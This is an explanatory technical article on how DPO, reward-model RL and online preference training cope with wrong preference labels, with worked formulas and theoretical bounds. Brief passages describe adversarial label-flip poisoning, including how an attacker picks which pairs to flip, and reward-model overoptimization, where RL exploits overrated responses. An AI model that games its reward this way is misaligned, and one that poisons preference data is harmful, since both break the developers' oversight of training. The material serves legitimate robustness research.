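# How offline and online preference optimization cope with wrong preference labels

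## Preference labels, offline and online training, and the kinds of label noise

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and labels one as better, and training then makes responses like that one more likely. Developers use it late in training to shape qualities such as helpfulness or tone that are easier to judge than to define. The approach assumes that the labels are mostly right, but annotators make mistakes, disagree, follow habits such as favouring long answers, and occasionally sabotage the data. The harm a wrong label does depends partly on how training uses it. The main division is between offline methods, which train on a fixed set of comparisons, and online methods, in which the model writes new responses as it trains.

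### From a comparison to a probability

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for places to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the user to avoid Paris and plan a trip in the countryside. The annotator picks the first. If the annotator had picked the second, the label would be wrong, but the texts would be the same.

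Annotators compare responses rather than score them because scoring is harder. In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*).

To learn from comparisons, training needs a rule that links quality to choice. Most of this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

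P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% probability of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% probability. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability.

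At a reward gap of 1, an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly still picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time, so some apparent errors belong to the clean data. Papers differ in how they define a clean label. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) treats a label drawn from the Bradley–Terry model as the true label and counts only later changes to it as noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines random flips relative to a dataset in which the better response is always labeled as preferred. The same 10% flip rate therefore leaves more labels on the lower-reward response in the first case than in the second.

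### Three ways of using the labels

Fixed-pair training is the simplest arrangement. Its standard form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Before training starts, the developer collects two responses to each prompt and has annotators label them. The collection then closes. Training runs through the stored pairs and minimizes, for each one,

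loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the response labeled as better and y⁻ is the other one. The model being trained gives a response the probability π(y|x), and the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, gives it π_ref(y|x). The parameter β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model. The expression has the Bradley–Terry form, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward.

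At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has since doubled the probability of y⁺ and halved that of y⁻. The implied reward gap is then only 0.14, the implied probability of the observed label is 53%, and the loss has fallen only slightly, to 0.63.

Developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred responses in the data. A wrong label then affects training in two ways, because the reference model also learns from the wrongly preferred response.

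Reward-model RL splits the work in two. It is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the usual template is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model family that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking became a set of pairs, six for four responses and thirty-six for nine. (A labeller who misplaces one response among nine can therefore spoil up to eight pairs at once.) From these pairs they trained a reward model, a network that gives a single response a numerical score, by minimizing

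−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This is Bradley–Terry again, now with an explicit reward. In the last stage the language model wrote responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) reinforced the responses that scored well. That stage aims to

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average E is over prompts and the current model's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The 31,000 prompts in the PPO stage had no human labels.

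Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this same objective. For any reward r, the model that maximizes it has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap, and the DPO loss remains. Given the same pairs, then, the two methods fit the same statistical model to the same labels. They differ in the responses on which they train the language model: stored ones in DPO, its own in PPO.

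Fresh-label training replaces the labels as well. Guo and colleagues drew a prompt, sampled two responses from the current model, had a second language model pick the better one, took a gradient step on the DPO loss, and repeated the process with the updated model. A visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, and human labels for that many would have cost far too much, so they used an AI judge.

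*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the loop formally, in rounds. Each new pair is added to a dataset, and the next model is trained on the whole dataset, so a wrong label from the first round is still used in the last. Guo and colleagues instead used each pair for only one update.

Rounds are slower with human annotators. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes weekly cycles at Anthropic and Meta in which crowdworkers judge the newest model's responses. Meta's Llama 2 project also started from 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in its training data throughout, so only some of its labels were fresh.

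| Setting | Usual example | Reuses old responses? | Reuses old labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pair training | DPO on a stored dataset | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-model RL | PPO with a frozen reward model | No | Yes, through the reward model |
| Fresh-label training | Online DPO with a human or AI judge | No | No, unless earlier rounds stay in the data |

### Online in which sense?

PPO generates new responses during training, but the human labels are usually collected beforehand, and the literature has no settled name for this combination. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, classes RLHF as online because the reward model gives feedback during training, but notes that other researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) likewise classes PPO as online and DPO as offline. Xiong and colleagues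 use the term "offline PPO" and reserve "online" for training that sends new queries to people. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as an inherently online problem that becomes offline because of cost.

The second usage is more informative about label noise. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the reward model in online RLHF learns from the same preference pairs as the offline method, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment returns the true reward. Sampling produces new text, but the score for that text still depends on the old labels. If annotators consistently mislabeled a type of case, a frozen reward model receives no new information that could correct the error.

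Experiments that vary one kind of freshness at a time show that both can matter. Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online PPO using equal numbers of human labels. For the offline version, they trained the reward model once, on responses from the original model. For the online version, they kept collecting labels on the current model's responses and retrained the reward model 19 more times. The two versions performed similarly on simple style tasks. On summarization, labellers preferred the online version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). Results from single runs on this task were noisy, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

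Guo and colleagues used fresh responses and the DPO loss throughout, but varied the source of the labels. Online DPO with a frozen reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with a live AI judge. Part of that gap may exist because the reward model learned its training labels imperfectly, not only because those labels were old.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the age of the responses instead. The model that wrote the responses lagged behind the model in training by a set number of updates, from one (fully online) to the whole run (offline). In every instruction-following run, the same fixed reward model scored the responses, and each DPO pair matched the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Going from offline to online DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge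 model compares responses, from 53% to 83%, without any new human judgements. The same reward model also scored responses in their runs with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with the average of its group. In their mathematics runs, by contrast, a program checked each new answer against a reference solution, which amounts to a new label.

So "online DPO" can mean fresh responses with fresh labels in one paper and fresh responses with old labels in another. A result about noise in one setting does not apply to the other.

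### Four kinds of label noise

An annotator means to choose the Notre-Dame response and clicks the wrong button. If this happens equally often on every pair, whatever the texts contain, the errors are random flips, and the flip rate ε is the probability that a label comes out reversed. At ε = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses and carry no information. Some random flips are deliberate. To protect annotators' privacy, a system can reverse each label with a known probability before the developer sees it, and Weng and colleagues analyse this scheme. (Their own ε is a privacy parameter and not the flip rate. A privacy parameter of 2 corresponds to a flip rate of about 12%.)

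People are more likely to disagree over two decent summaries of the same article than over a good answer and an absurd one. Im and Li model this by letting the correct label appear with probability σ(gap/ω), where the gap is the true difference in reward and a larger ω means a less certain annotator. Setting ω = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. A pair with a gap of 2 gets the wrong label 12% of the time at ω = 1 and 38% of the time at ω = 4. A pair with almost no gap gets the wrong label about half the time at either value.

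This kind of noise can change as training proceeds. Ziegler and colleagues noted that the responses in each comparison came from a single model, so similar outputs played a large role in their data, and even careful labellers often disagreed on them. Guo and colleagues add that better responses are harder to tell apart. A fresh label may therefore be less reliable than an old label on two responses of very uneven quality.

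Systematic bias is error that depends on a feature of the response. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues think some labellers probably used copying as a quick check for accuracy. AI judges can also favour a response because of its position in the pair, so Guo and colleagues had theirs score each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

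When labels are flipped at random with ε below one half, the majority of many independent labels on a pair is usually right. Collecting more labels doesn't correct for bias, because the majority will reflect the same bias.

The fourth kind is adversarial corruption. Somebody with access to the labelling might reverse every pair that mentions a competitor's product and leave the rest alone. Weng and colleagues use a model from robust statistics, in which each label has probability α, below one half, of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the true one. An adversary may leave some of those labels correct, so α is an upper bound on the error rate. Random flips at rate ε are the special case in which α equals ε and every corrupted label is reversed. In the online analysis, the adversary chooses the bad distribution for each round independently of the other samples, so the model does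 not cover a stronger adversary who reads the dataset before picking targets.

Real datasets can contain all four at once, and a single figure for "noise" conceals the mixture.

### Poor responses and the meaning of robustness

A correct label can still teach the model little if both responses are bad. Suppose one response to the Paris question invents a cathedral and the other refuses to answer. An annotator can correctly mark the better one, but the DPO loss then rewards the model only for making one bad response more likely relative to the other. Flipping or removing labels cannot fix this. The problem is coverage, which means how well the responses in the data represent those a good model would write.

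On four datasets with no added noise, Tang and colleagues found that their online method generally outperformed the offline one when both had moved equally far from the starting model. They tested the quality of the stored responses as a separate explanation for this gap, but it did not convincingly account for it. An offline method may therefore do worse than an online one at a flip rate of 30% only because it already did worse without added noise.

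Robustness therefore has to be measured by how much performance a method loses as noise rises, not by its final score. If S(ε) is the score after training at flip rate ε, the loss is S(0) − S(ε). For adversarial corruption, α replaces ε. Suppose two methods are scored by their win rate against the starting model, where 50% means no improvement. As noise rises, the first falls from 80% to 70% and the second from 65% to 62%. The first is better at both noise levels, but the second is more robust. Comparing the drops slightly overstates the second method's advantage, because it had less improvement to lose. The gap is smaller when measured by the share of the original improvement that survives, which is 67% for the first method and 80% for the second.

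The stopping point can also distort the measurement. In Guo and colleagues' runs, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, although nobody had corrupted any labels. Tang and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall for both offline and online methods as the model moved away from its starting point. A comparison at one late checkpoint can therefore make ordinary overfitting look like an effect of label noise.

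Im and Li measure how often the trained model ranks new pairs correctly, which suits their theory. But Tang and colleagues found that offline training made models better at ranking pairs and worse at writing responses, with little correlation between the two abilities. So as ε rises, a method may produce models that write worse responses even if their ranking accuracy holds steady.

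## How a wrong label changes what each method learns

### Random flips shrink the learned gap

Take one prompt with two responses, and let η be the probability that an annotator prefers the better one when nothing corrupts the label. Random flips then reverse a fraction ε of the labels. In the resulting data, the better response wins with probability

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε

The term (1 − ε)η counts wins that no flip touched, and ε(1 − η) counts losses that a flip turned into wins.

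With many labels on a pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the learned reward gap equals the log-odds of winning. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive this gap in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* as log(η/(1 − η)) for clean labels and log(q/(1 − q)) for noisy ones. If a response wins with probability η = 0.9 under clean labels and a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels are flipped, q is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The gap then falls from 2.20 to 1.05, so the model learns a little under half of the true difference.

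The shrinkage is uneven. At the same flip rate of 20%, clear preferences lose far more than close ones:

| True preference η | Observed preference q | True gap | Learned gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

When a fifth of the labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference cannot produce a learned gap above log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) expresses the effect in probabilities: flips move the model's prediction towards one half by 2ε|η − ½|, or 16 percentage points when η is 0.9. An excellent response and a good one therefore end up with similar leads over a bad one.

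The order of the two responses stays the same, however, as long as ε is below ½. Subtracting ½ from both sides of the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½), so q stays on the same side of ½ as η. At ε = ½ there is no preference between the responses, and above ½ the preference reverses.

A reward function can improve a model even if the reward values are wrong, as long as it ranks all responses correctly. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that the model that maximizes such a reward under the usual KL penalty earns a higher expected true reward than the reference model, though the improvement may be tiny. They assume that the reference model gives every response some probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward.

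It also requires a correct ranking of all responses, which a correct order within each compared pair does not guarantee. DPO and reward models both give each response a single score, and gaps shrunk by wrong labels do not add up as true gaps do. Suppose response A is compared only with a very bad response C, with a true gap of 5.5. Response B is linked to C by a chain of five comparisons, each with a true gap of 1, so A is really better than B by 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the gap between A and C shrinks to 1.37, while each gap in the chain shrinks only to 0.57, which puts B 2.85 above C. The fitted scores therefore rank B above A, even though the labels were flipped at random. Frequent direct comparisons between A and B would counteract this.

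### Unequal flips can reverse the order

Suppose annotators like long answers and the better response is the short one. Without this habit, 60% of labels would favour it. The habit reverses 40% of the labels that should have gone to the short response but only 10% of those that should have gone to the long one. The short response now wins with probability

q = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40

The learned gap has gone from +0.41 to −0.41, even though both flip rates are below one half and only 28% of the labels are wrong overall. Uniform flips at 28% would have left q at 0.54, and the short response would still have ranked first. At the unequal rates, the short response loses its lead on every pair where fewer than 80% of clean labels would favour it, and more data with the same flip rates makes the model more confident in the wrong order.

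Two papers appear to rule this out. Liang and colleagues state that unequal flip rates are equivalent to equal ones in preference data, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. Nishimori and colleagues develop the argument formally, replacing the two flip rates with their weighted average. The argument works for errors that depend on position. If an annotator clicks the left-hand response too often and the developer randomizes the sides, the habit favors each response equally often.

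A preference for long text behaves differently, because it favours the longer response whichever side it appears on. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate unequal noise with an annotator who always favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's, a preference that likewise depends on the response and not its position. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes the noise does not depend on the particular pair, so the equivalence does not cover their example.

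### Why the two methods agree in the ideal case

With unlimited data, the reward model's best gap for a pair is also log(q/(1 − q)), so wrong labels shrink or reverse it too. Because the DPO loss is derived from the same objective as the reinforcement learning stage, both methods then reach the same policy (the model's distribution over responses).

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The two methods have the same set of optimal policies if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, the language model can represent the best DPO policy, and both methods optimize perfectly. The theorem holds for a dataset of any size, however its labels arose, so it applies to noisy labels too. With full coverage and unlimited data, there is only one optimal policy, but when the data has gaps, many policies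 can fit equally well and the two methods may settle on different ones.

Swamy and colleagues also point out that passing data through a reward model can only lose information about the preferences, and that sampling from the language model adds no new information about them. Any difference in how the methods cope with noise must therefore arise because the ideal conditions don't hold or because new labels were added.

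*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares reward-model RL with DPO when one model has too little capacity to represent its target. Reward-model RL matches or outperforms DPO when only the language model is too limited, but DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is. A mismatch in capacity is realistic, since InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model.

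The two methods can also perform differently when data is finite. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the model outputs two tokens (units of text) and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, a reward model that exploits this simplicity has an estimation error of order k log d / n, against d/n for DPO. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is 69/n against 1,000/n. DPO does worse because its language model must learn, token by token, how promising each partial response is. That quantity combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, so it no longer depends on only k features.

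In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, Shi and colleagues likewise found that an explicit reward model learned preferences better than DPO as data became scarcer. They did not flip labels, and their theory assumes labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the connection to noise is indirect. Flips make each label less informative, so a noisy dataset behaves somewhat like a smaller one, and flips should do less harm to a method that needs fewer labels.

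Swamy and colleagues offer a related explanation for why reward-model RL often performs better in practice. On many tasks, recognizing a good response is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal under simple rules. If so, scattered wrong labels would have less influence, because no simple rule fits them. This claim about wrong labels is an inference, and it fails for systematic bias, because a rule like "longer is better" is very simple.

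### How much weight a flipped pair gets

The ideal case describes where training would end. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each parameter update, describes how a wrong label acts along the way. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO updates the model on each pair in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

Here m is the margin, the implicit reward of the response labelled better minus that of the other. The bracketed term raises the probability of the response labelled better and lowers that of the other. The pair's weight, σ(−m), is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, close to zero when the response labelled better has a much higher reward, and close to one when it has a much lower reward.

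Suppose the model has learned to favour the better response by a margin of 3. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.05. If the label is flipped, the margin is −3 and the weight is 0.95, about twenty times as much. If 10% of labels are flipped and the pairs are otherwise alike, the flipped pairs contribute 0.095 to the average weight and the correctly labelled pairs contribute 0.043, so the flipped pairs account for about 69% of the total.

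| Margin in favour of the better response | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Share of total weight from 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% |

This doesn't mean that flips cause 69% of the damage, because a model with a margin of 3 is more confident than the labels justify. Labels with 10% flips support a margin of at most log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and in that row clean and flipped pairs pull equally hard. Given unlimited data, the flipped pairs would pull the margin back to 2.2 without changing which response ranks higher. On a finite dataset, a large model can also reduce its loss by memorizing the flipped pairs one by one, and the weighting directs training towards them.

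Liang and colleagues consider the weighting risky because the label may be wrong when the model contradicts it. But Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate. The corrected losses discussed later change the weighting instead of removing it.

A high loss is also not a reliable sign of a wrong label. Liang and colleagues consider two pairs, one labelled correctly and one flipped, in a dataset where 30% of labels are flipped. In each pair, one response would be preferred 60% of the time without the flips. The correctly labelled pair is guaranteed a lower loss only if the model's predicted probabilities are already within four percentage points of their final values, which is hard to achieve halfway through training.

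The weights for a pair's clean and flipped labels always add up to one, so flipping the label changes the update by β times the bracket, whatever the margin. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this property in a simplified "log-linear" model, which scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. In that model, the bracket is the difference between the two responses' features, so the effect of a flip stays constant throughout training. A flip does the most harm when the two responses differ most, which an attacker can use to choose which labels to flip.

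*PORT* (2026), a paper on reweighting individual tokens, calls the difference between the noisy and clean gradients the gradient bias. For random flips, the expected bias on a pair is the flip rate ε times the change in the gradient from one flip, so doubling ε doubles the expected bias.

Reward-model training weights preference pairs the same way. Its gradient replaces log π with the score r and drops the factor β, but the weight is still σ(−m), where m is now the difference between two scores. At a margin of 3, if 10% of labels are flipped, they again supply 69% of the weight. Training a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but a wrong label changes the reward model's scores instead of directly changing the policy.

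### Mislabelled text and mistaken scores

DPO updates the model on stored text, so if a wrong label marks as preferred a response that advises a tourist to avoid Paris, the gradient raises the probability of those words. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that promoting a bad response does more harm than suppressing a good one. A model can usually produce many other good answers if one is suppressed, but any probability a bad answer gains is taken from the other answers, because probabilities must add up to one. The paper is concerned with poor text in the preferred position, and its filtering experiments do not change the labels. Flipping the label on a pair with one good and one bad response does both kinds of harm.

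In reward-model RL, the same label changes only the scorer. The language model never trains on the Paris response unless it generates something similar. If the preferred answer addresses the question in hundreds of other pairs, the scorer may still give such a response a low score, and the error averages out. DPO can also average out errors, because all pairs share the model's parameters, but the scorer may have an advantage if the pattern it has to learn is simpler.

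A disadvantage of training against a reward model is that reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses, including those scored too high by mistake. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of response by 0.5. In the ideal solution, this multiplies that response's odds against the others by exp(0.5/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.1. When PPO samples such a response, the high score makes it more common, so PPO samples it more often. An underrated response becomes rare. Training therefore favours overestimates even when the reward model's errors are balanced overall. Morimura and colleagues call this reward-model overoptimization; others call it exploiting the reward model.

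Shrinking all score gaps uniformly does not lead to exploitation within a pair, because the better response still scores higher. Exploitation requires uneven errors, such as those left by chance in a small dataset or by annotators who favor a particular style. DPO's implicit reward also contains errors, and Shi and colleagues note that the DPO policy is optimal for that reward by construction. But DPO does not sample new text during training and move toward whatever scores highest.

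*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) reports an experiment that gives little evidence that the reward model averages out label errors. They trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews positively, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 preference pairs. With clean labels, DPO and PPO both scored 0.99. With noisy labels, DPO scored 0.88 after 1,000 steps and PPO scored 0.78. Training PPO's reward model with a loss corrected for the flip rate raised its score to 0.94, so much of PPO's decline came from how the reward model had learned from the labels. Scores varied widely between individual reviews, and DPO dropped to 0.72 partway through training. The experiment shows that random flips can badly hurt RL with a reward model, but it is weak evidence that DPO is generally more robust.

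Fresh-label training can correct such errors because annotators label responses that the model currently writes. If they also flip 20% of labels, each new pair still has a shrunken gap. But once an overrated response becomes common, annotators compare it with alternatives, and most of their labels oppose it. Annotators with a shared bias would repeat the same error on the new responses, and the build-up of errors over rounds is a separate problem. In Shi and colleagues' theory, online DPO with newly sampled pairs and labels from the true preferences can outperform both offline DPO and reward-model RL when the reward model and language model are equally limited. It may fall short of reward-model RL when only the language model is too limited.

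### The part played by β

The parameter β determines how strongly the reward gap implied by noisy labels affects the model, but it does not change the gap itself. Suppose the model chooses between two responses to which the reference model gives equal probability. With β = 1 and the earlier example of η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, a model trained on clean labels picks the better response 90% of the time, and one trained on noisy labels picks it 74% of the time. Lowering β to 0.48 restores the 90%, because dividing the smaller gap by a smaller number makes up for the shrinkage.

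Lowering β makes the model worse when wrong labels have reversed the order of the responses. In the example with the short and long answers, the model picks the better response 40% of the time at β = 1, 30% at β = 0.48 and 2% at β = 0.1. A low β therefore helps when errors are random and data are plentiful, but it is dangerous when errors favour one kind of response. A high β weakens the effect of all labels, which limits both the harm from wrong ones and the benefit from correct ones.

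In reward-model RL, developers can change β after training the reward model and rerun only the RL stage. In DPO, β is part of the loss that fits the labels, and it determines how far the response probabilities must move to fit each one. A margin of 3 requires a difference of 30 between the two log-ratios log(π/π_ref) at β = 0.1, but only 6 at β = 0.5. To memorize a flipped label by turning a margin of 3 into −3, the model must change that difference by 60 at β = 0.1 and by 12 at β = 0.5.

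Chowdhury and colleagues derive an error bound for a corrected version of DPO that worsens as β approaches zero or becomes very large, and they conclude that β needs tuning. These effects are derived from formulas, and measurements of them are scarcer. Nishimori and colleagues, for example, kept β at 0.1 for every method and flip rate in their language-model experiments, so we can't tell from their results whether noisier data require a different value.

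### Repeated passes through the data

The shrinkage formula assumes many labels on each pair, but most pairs in a preference dataset have only one. For such a pair, the observed preference for the labeled winner is 100%, so the log-odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the label is right or wrong. The margin stays finite because the model shares parameters across pairs and training eventually stops.

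This is why the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset, can matter. Early in training, all pairs have similar weights and clean pairs outnumber flipped ones, so the model mostly learns what the majority of labels have in common. Later, clean pairs have small weights and flipped pairs have large ones, and each further pass gives the model another chance to fit the flipped labels.

Nishimori and colleagues trained a reward model for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. With the standard loss, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% without added flips to 66.2% when 30% of the labels were randomly flipped. At that rate, the larger digit in every pair is still more likely to be labeled as preferred, so the drop in accuracy comes from finite training. A noise-tolerant loss reached 80.9% with equally noisy training data, so the labels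 still contained much of the information about which digit was better. These results are consistent with the model memorizing wrong labels, but the researchers did not compare shorter and longer training.

Im and Li analyse the other extreme, in which training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. A model trained this way can tolerate flip rates close to one half if its internal representations clearly separate the two kinds of example. Their language-model runs lasted two epochs, and they too did not vary the number of epochs.

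Damage can also appear during the first epoch, before any pair repeats. In the film-review experiment, DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 onwards. Each step used 16 pairs, so the lowest score came after 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs. Repetition cannot explain that drop, and stopping after one epoch would not have prevented it.

In reward-model RL, developers choose both how long to train the reward model and how long to run PPO. Training the reward model for more epochs gives it more chances to memorize wrong labels. Additional PPO steps don't revisit those labels, but they give the language model more time to find responses that the reward model overrates. A developer who stops reward-model training early can therefore still run PPO for too long.

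## Mathematical guarantees under random and corrupted labels

Calculations on single pairs show what a wrong label does, but not how much worse the finished model will be. To address that, learning theorists prove limits on how far a trained model can fall short of the best one, given the number and quality of labels. The best current limits for fixed-pair and fresh-label training contain the same noise terms, but the coefficient multiplying those terms differs, depending on which responses the training can learn from.

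### What a suboptimality bound measures

Let J(π) be the average true reward of the responses that a policy π writes. A suboptimality bound limits the gap

J(π*) − J(π̂)

where π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one that training produces. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the bound is 0.1, the trained model gives up at most a tenth of the range.

Such bounds usually hold with probability at least 1 − δ, which allows for an unlucky dataset, and omit constant factors, as the symbol ≲ indicates. They are upper bounds, so if noise raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.5, a larger gap becomes possible but isn't proven to occur. A lower bound, by contrast, proves that every algorithm must lose at least a certain amount on some problem.

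### Coverage and coverability

An offline method learns only from the stored responses, so its guarantee depends on coverage. Weng and colleagues assume that the stored responses came from the reference model and measure coverage by

C(π*) = E[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where the average is over the responses that the best policy writes. Suppose that the best policy always gives the same answer to the Paris question. If the reference model writes that answer 4% of the time, C is 25. If the reference model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000, and a dataset of a few thousand pairs may not contain it at all. A low value therefore means good coverage.

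This version of coverage concerns a single policy, whereas all-policy coverage takes the worst value over every policy that training could produce. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, calls all-policy coverage a strong condition that is difficult to satisfy.

Online training can write a missing response and get it labelled, but it has to find that response first. The difficulty of the search depends on how varied the policies in the class are. Coverability measures this variety:

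C_cov = min over μ of [ max over π and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ]

Here μ can be any distribution of responses, so the formula gives the worst-case coverage under the best possible data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that coverability depends only on the task and the policy class, not on any actual dataset.

Whether online or offline training has the better guarantee can depend on how often the reference model writes the best answer. For example, a class might contain four policies, each of which always gives a different answer. The best μ gives each answer a probability of one quarter, so coverability is 4. If the reference model writes the best answer once in 10,000 attempts, the offline coefficient C is 10,000, and online training has a large advantage. If it writes the best answer 80% of the time, C is only 1.25, which is smaller than the online coefficient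 of 4.

The guarantee for the online algorithm that Weng and colleagues analyse also requires active exploration. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, and an extra term in the objective pushes probability away from the reference model's responses. Ordinary online DPO lacks this term but may still reach new responses, because a better policy generates better training data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for linear models. Well-chosen initial responses produce a first policy with good coverage, and sampling from that policy then gives accurate estimates for the kinds of response that the best policy generates.

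### The cost of random flips

Weng and colleagues prove bounds for both settings. With n stored pairs, or T online rounds with one label each, their bounds are

offline gap ≲ κ · [ √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ) / (1 − 2ε) + α ]

online gap ≲ κ_cov · [ √( log(|Π|T/δ) / T ) / (1 − 2ε) + α ]

|Π| is the number of policies in the class. The coefficient κ grows with the square root of C(π*), and κ_cov with the square root of C_cov. The square-root term inside the brackets is the statistical error, which comes from having a limited number of labels.

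Random flips enlarge that error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). This follows from the earlier formula q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½), where η is the clean preference and q the observed one. A learner that knows ε can estimate q and solve for η, but this divides any error in the estimate of q by 1 − 2ε. With 10,000 labels on an evenly matched pair, the standard error of q is about 0.005. At ε = 0.4, the standard error of η is five times as large, or 0.025.

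Statistical error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a fivefold increase in error takes 25 times as many labels. In the table, p is Weng and colleagues' privacy parameter, and ε = 1/(1 + e^p).

| Flip rate ε | Privacy parameter p | Statistical error multiplied by | Labels needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.67 | 2.8 times |
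| 0.30 | 0.85 | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 0.38 | 0.50 | 4.1 | 17 times |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 5 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 10 | 100 times |

Raising the flip rate ε from 0 to 10% increases the number of labels needed by slightly more than half, while raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples that number. A set of 50,000 labels is statistically equivalent to 18,000 clean labels at ε = 0.2 and to 2,000 at ε = 0.4.

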